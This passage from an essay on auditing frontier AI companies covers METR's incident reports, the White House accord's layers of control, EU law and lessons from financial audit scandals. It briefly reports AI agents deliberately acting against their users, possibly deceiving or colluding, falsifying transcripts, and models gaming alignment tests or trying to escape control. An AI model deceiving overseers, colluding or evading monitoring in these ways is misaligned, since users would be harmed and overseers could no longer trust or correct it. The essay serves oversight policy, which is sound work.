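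METR has some experience of comparing companies from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* argues for regular assessments of a whole company over checks on single models at release. The Hugging Face incident supports this, because a check at release would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

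METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, root-cause investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause.

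To find the root cause of an incident, investigators would need to do more than read transcripts. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data, an experiment called an ablation, to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. The terms of the July investigation largely prevented investigators from finding the root cause.

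### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
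- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

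These dates are awkward because companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. The standards are also internal, so a company with undemanding ones could pass easily. The auditor's task is vague too. In September it was to assess whether controls work, but the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". These tasks differ, since an auditor could test every control without forming an opinion on whether the model is safe.

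Anthropic and OpenAI may not need to hire anyone new, since both have presented their existing evaluators as part of how they comply with the accord. The four layers and the December dates leave open who picks the auditor's sample and whether the public sees the report.

The companies' promises are voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that President Trump called them "morally binding" but that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

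### Duties under European law

The EU has a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose models. One of its commitments requires the companies that sign it to make somebody responsible for checking that they manage severe risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The commitment lets each company choose who does the checking, so it allows an internal audit team, which Gomez and colleagues think could fill this role.

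The AI Act goes further in one respect, because Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it is complying or when the model may pose a severe risk. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a company that refuses. This power is the closest existing match for the public inspector in the table. But the law covers models put on the EU market, and it is doubtful how far the power extends to a research model used only inside the company.

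### What financial auditing got right and wrong

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to require AI audits modeled on financial audits, done by professional auditors who follow set standards and answer to a public regulator. In one of their examples, customers complain that an insurer's AI system charges too much in some parts of town. The auditor submits test applications, confirms the pattern and traces it to out-of-date accident data. The insurer changes its controls, and later audits check that the change has worked.

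US law has required listed companies to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s, and investors can sue an auditor who approves false figures used to sell shares. Detailed auditing standards often followed scandals. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had recorded millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but not the warehouses, which was normal at the time. The profession then made it standard practice to inspect inventory and to confirm directly with customers what they owed. Someone auditing an AI agent who reads transcripts without comparing them with an outside record can be deceived in much the same way, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI showed.

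Standards and lawsuits did not remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded by creating the PCAOB to set standards and inspect auditors. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. Companies still pay their auditors, both in the United States and elsewhere. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist, after its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years.

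In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different way of auditing factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of pollution than one of a model's intentions.

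Some current AI evaluators would have difficulty meeting accountants' independence rules. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One evaluator it has chosen, the consulting firm Accenture, also helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership with Anthropic announced in December 2025. That resembles the mix of auditing and other business that Congress restricted after Enron.

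METR has a different problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The objection is right on the last line of the table, since METR can embarrass a company but can't order it to do anything.

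Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that the claimants argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. A court can order a company to hand over records, which none of OpenAI's four assessors can do. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and fear of one may make a company more reluctant to let an auditor put things in writing.

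### Objections and replies

Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic points out that some evidence about its safety work would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, restricting the most sensitive material to a secure environment, and limiting how long access lasts. These measures address leaks by auditors, but the public still can't see the evidence and, as with the July investigation, has to trust the auditor's assurance that nothing important is missing.

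Audits also take money and time. The engineers who give interviews, find documents and follow up on findings are often the ones who would otherwise be improving the safeguards. A company could keep the cost down by starting with governance and monitoring, where ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work, and reserving AI specialists for the models. This would also ease the shortage of auditors. METR currently works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one small organisation's mistakes or loyalties could affect what the public knows about two of the leading developers.

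In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three July investigators, raises the more basic worry that talk of "auditing" is premature. An accountant compares a company's figures with agreed rules, but AI companies don't make standard claims about safety that anyone could check in this way. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may simply have learned the test. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence itself more public, since nobody can develop standards from private judgements.

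Cotra is persuasive about the models but less so about the procedures around them. An auditor doesn't need a theory of alignment to establish whether a monitor was running on 11 July, how many severe alerts arrived in October, or how long staff took to pause the work. Companies could have these facts audited now, while researchers work on the harder questions.

The accord covers companies that train and deploy the most powerful models. An audit of OpenAI or Anthropic could show that a model rarely misbehaves in tests, or that a checker sold with it works as described. Such an audit couldn't show whether the furniture maker's gate contains the call-back rule, whether the agent has its own login, or whether Marsh really telephones suppliers.

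Many small companies in Britain don't need an audit of their accounts, so nobody from outside may ask these questions. The furniture maker can still buy a much smaller audit. It could pay an accountant who had no part in setting up the agent to list every change of bank details from the past year, using the supplier database rather than the agent's log. The accountant would then look for each call on the phone bill and ring a few suppliers to ask which account is theirs. The managing director should agree in advance that the accountant chooses which suppliers to ring and reports directly to the director, not through the finance manager, who wrote the rules.
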